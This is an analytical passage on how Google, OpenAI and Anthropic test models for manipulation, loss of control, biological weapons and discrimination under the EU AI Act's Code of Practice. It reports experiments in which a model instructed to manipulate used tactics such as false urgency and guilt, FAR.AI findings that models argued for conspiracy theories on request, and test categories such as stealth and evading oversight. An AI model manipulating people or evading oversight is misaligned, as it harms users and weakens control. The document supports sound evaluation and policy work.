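The Code describes loss of control at least as vaguely as harmful manipulation. In November 2025 Google had no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk was acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for stealth and awareness. By October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted at least 30 pages to loss of control. The Code's wording had not changed, so a vague entry does not prevent a company that is worried about a risk from developing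 tests for it.

Google's assessment of manipulation is also substantial. It fills 15 pages of the October report, compared with 12 for CBRN weapons and seven for cybersecurity, and includes testing by outsiders. However, Google's tests of its safeguards against misuse cover only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. This may be because the model was not close to Google's critical level for manipulation, since the company concentrates its safeguards on models that approach such a level. Google also has no tracked level for manipulation.

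### An experiment on 10,101 people

Before testing a model for manipulation, a company has to decide how manipulation differs from persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Google's results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and letting them weigh those facts, and manipulation as bypassing people's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. To make manipulation measurable, they chose eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

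The researchers then ran nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investment and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read information cards, while the rest discussed the policy with the model for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not instructed to use those tactics and was told not to deceive anyone.

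Afterwards the participants rated the policy again. They could also sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the group, and they explained this at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 people who read the cards change sides, and 33 of 100 who talk to the model do. The odds are 20 to 80 and 33 to 67, so the odds ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the model was no more effective than the cards.

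| Topic | Where the model clearly beat the cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening views, changing views, willingness to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Investment | Strengthening views, changing views, willingness to stake money | More people strengthened their views |
| Health | Changing views, but only with instructions to manipulate | More people changed their views |

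In the health studies, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

In the policy studies, the model used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet it was not significantly better at changing people's views or behaviour when it used the tactics more often. A company therefore cannot infer how many people a model would sway from an easy count of manipulative sentences. The studies' counts also came from another AI model, whose accuracy the researchers had checked only for conversations about policy.

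The results also differed by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the three countries is in the EU, whose market the AI Act is meant to protect, so the results may not apply to people in the EU.

### From the experiment to a release decision

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. The model stayed below Google's alert threshold, which is meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level, so Google judged the risk acceptable.

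It is hard to infer large-scale harm from such an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure small effects and treat them as a sign of larger ones. A participant giving up a dollar for an invented charity is a far smaller effect than a distorted election. The experiments also do not separate manipulation from other persuasion, since a participant who changed sides may have responded to a good argument.

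Comparing each new model with the one before can also miss a large increase in manipulativeness over several years, because each step may be too small to be statistically significant.

Because manipulation is a specified risk, Google has to assess it again for the next model, despite the finding of no significant increase. If manipulation were a conditional risk, Google could have used that finding to argue that the risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities, and stopped assessing it.

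OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, which fits its definition of harmful manipulation as mainly coordinated campaigns. A test before release would reveal little about a campaign that posts harmless-looking messages from thousands of fake accounts, but monitoring might reveal the pattern. Google's researchers are more concerned with how a conversation affects one person, which an experiment can measure. Each company's method suits its own definition, and the Code's phrase "strategic distortion" is broad enough to cover both definitions.

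Monitoring cannot replace a decision before release, because it can discover a campaign only after the campaign has begun, and a company has little chance of seeing what happens to text that users copy to other sites. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office described data on how people use a model after release as something that "can complement pre-deployment evaluations". That supports OpenAI's interest in monitoring but does not justify the absence of a test.

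FAR.AI, a non-profit, ran a simpler test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measuring how often models try to persuade someone of a harmful or false view when a user asks them to. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus did so almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful topics. In a later round, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had improved and Google's had got worse. The test doesn't measure whether the persuasion succeeds, so it could not support a capability tier by itself, but a provider could run it before every release.

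### Biological weapons

If vague wording were the main cause of uneven testing, companies would likely test a well-defined risk in similar ways. Biological weapons are a good example of such a risk, since few people disagree about what they are.

Google tests the model extensively, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions and experts who try to extract information that would help an attacker more than an internet search would. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with either AI models or the internet alone. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people time, but was of little use to less trained people and sometimes hindered them.

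OpenAI and Google measure CBRN danger against different baselines. OpenAI's second CBRN tier covers a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's experts compare the model with what is on the internet now. A model could easily help much more than the tools of 2021 but only slightly more than today's internet, so it might cross OpenAI's line but not Google's.

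A company can also change its own thresholds. Google's earlier model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning. It did not do significantly better on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google says the new threshold reflects real-world harm more accurately, which may well be right, and it kept its safeguards in place. But the Code let Google make this change without the AI Office's approval.

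GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. It identifies three problems for the AI Office:

- Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the Office cannot easily compare their results.
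- Providers mostly test the version they release to the public. They pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which selected users get access on special terms.
- The Office has little insight into how providers monitor new findings about biological risk and respond to them.

GovAI recommends, among other things, that providers report in a standard format how much a model would help an attacker, and link each capability threshold to a named response. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI has an interest here, since it belongs to a consortium that the AI Office has hired to work on CBRN risks. Still, the different baselines at OpenAI and Google support its recommendation of a standard format.

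Precise wording therefore seems to determine whether companies test for a risk, but not how. For biological weapons, the vague part is how much help is too much.

### Testing outside the systemic-risk assessment

Companies also test their models for harms that the Code covers only conditionally, but usually under other policies. It matters to a job applicant whether a bad result on such a test could delay a release.

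Google's framework treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the defined capability levels, so a model that marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names could pass. Google handles other risks through separate responsibility practices, and it notes that considerations outside the framework can lead to stricter safeguards. Biased rankings might therefore delay a release, but the framework sets no level of bias that would require a delay.

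Google considers a wide range of risks before it selects the ones the framework covers, but it does not name the risks it rejected or give its reasons.

OpenAI's assessment partly covers election integrity, as a form of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has published no tiers for that risk, so no published test result would stop a release. Anthropic does research on elections, child safety and discrimination, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy don't cover that research.

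Privacy is harder to place, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An assistant with access to someone's medical emails and work calendar might tell an employer why that person needs a day off. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the AI Act does not deal adequately with information that moves between parts of a person's life in this way, or with the fairness of agents' decisions. It describes the Code's requirements on misuse and cybersecurity as extensive. Providers that focus mainly on preventing misuse are therefore following the Code's emphasis as well as their own priorities.

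### What public benchmarks measure

A lack of suitable tests could also explain why companies neglect some risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

The researchers reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They selected five of these and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. After comparing a language model's judgments with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions, they used the model to match the questions to the Code's lists.

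On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% to unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without human help.

The zeros overstate the gap in testing because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and specialised tests such as SecureBio's, which OpenAI and Anthropic used for biological risks. Companies also write their own tests, such as Google's stealth challenges. Still, the results show that a provider could not assess loss of control with these popular benchmarks, so a company without the staff to develop its own tests would have few ways to test for it.

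Discrimination, by contrast, has a large benchmark. BBQ, one of the six, contains 58,492 questions about social bias, 30% of the collection. A typical question describes two people of different ages or ethnic groups and asks which of them did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. A fair model answers that it cannot know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ, according to the documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed.

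BBQ would not be enough to show whether a model discriminates in recruitment, because a model can answer its questions correctly and still rank CVs unfairly. But a provider that wanted to measure discrimination could start with BBQ, a large public test, and add tests with paired CVs. Providers have had to invent most of their methods for testing loss of control.

### What the AI Office pays to have evaluated

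The AI Office is also buying tests of its own. It offered contracts worth 9.08 million euros in six lots, five of them for particular systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the budgets.

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| CBRN weapons | €1.8 million |
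| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |

The fifth lot, on sociotechnical risks, goes beyond the Code's four specified risks. "Sociotechnical" usually refers to harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, such as biased hiring. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes all five lots as dedicated to "specific systemic risks". The Commission was therefore willing to call these risks systemic, and to spend as much on them as on manipulation, although the Code does not always require providers to assess them. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won a contract to develop risk models and evaluations for these risks.

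FAR.AI leads the consortium for CBRN risks and will also test models for manipulation as a subcontractor, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consortium will also help develop standardised reporting on CBRN risks, similar to what GovAI, one of its members, recommends. Another member, SecureBio (2026), will write the biological tests.

In each of the five lots, the contractors are to produce a risk model, scenarios, thresholds and new tests. The Commission will keep the tests private, which stops providers from training their models to pass them. But it also means that a provider without a good method for measuring manipulation will not get one from these contracts. The thresholds could help providers more, if the Office publishes them.

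### Vague wording, immature methods or low concern

A company may do little testing for a risk because it does not know what the risk category covers, because nobody has a good way to test for it, or because the company does not think the risk is serious. These reasons can overlap, but the first calls for clearer guidance from the AI Office, the second for better tests and the third for stricter enforcement.

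A lack of methods only partly explains why OpenAI has not run manipulation experiments with individuals. Google's researchers published their protocol and materials in March 2026, two months before OpenAI published its framework. OpenAI could reply that the protocol tests individual conversations, whereas it is worried about coordinated campaigns. If that is the reason, the wording matters, because the Code's entry allows both readings. The AI Office could test this by stating that it expects experiments with individuals. If OpenAI then began them within a few months, without any new method becoming available, the vague wording had probably been the obstacle.

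Low concern is harder to detect, since a company has little reason to admit it. Loss of control is also a vague term with almost no public tests, yet Google and OpenAI have both put considerable work into it. If a company overcomes these obstacles for one risk but cites them as reasons for doing little about another, it is probably less worried about the second. This inference is uncertain, because companies can reuse their existing coding and hacking tasks to test for loss of control, while tests of manipulation need thousands of people.

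Neither the word "discrimination" nor a lack of methods can explain why providers leave this risk out of their systemic-risk assessments. The remaining explanations are low concern and the unclear condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company's internal records could show which is right. The condition was decisive if the company's lawyers compared the bias of old and new models and concluded that the risk did not qualify. If nobody made the comparison, the company was probably not concerned enough to try.

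Outsiders may soon get better access to such records. On 27 November 2026, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. With access to internal models, staff and documents, they could find out whether a team had tried to measure manipulation and failed, or the company had never assigned anyone to the task. The Office has not yet decided which systemic risks suit this approach and lists this as a question for the workshop.
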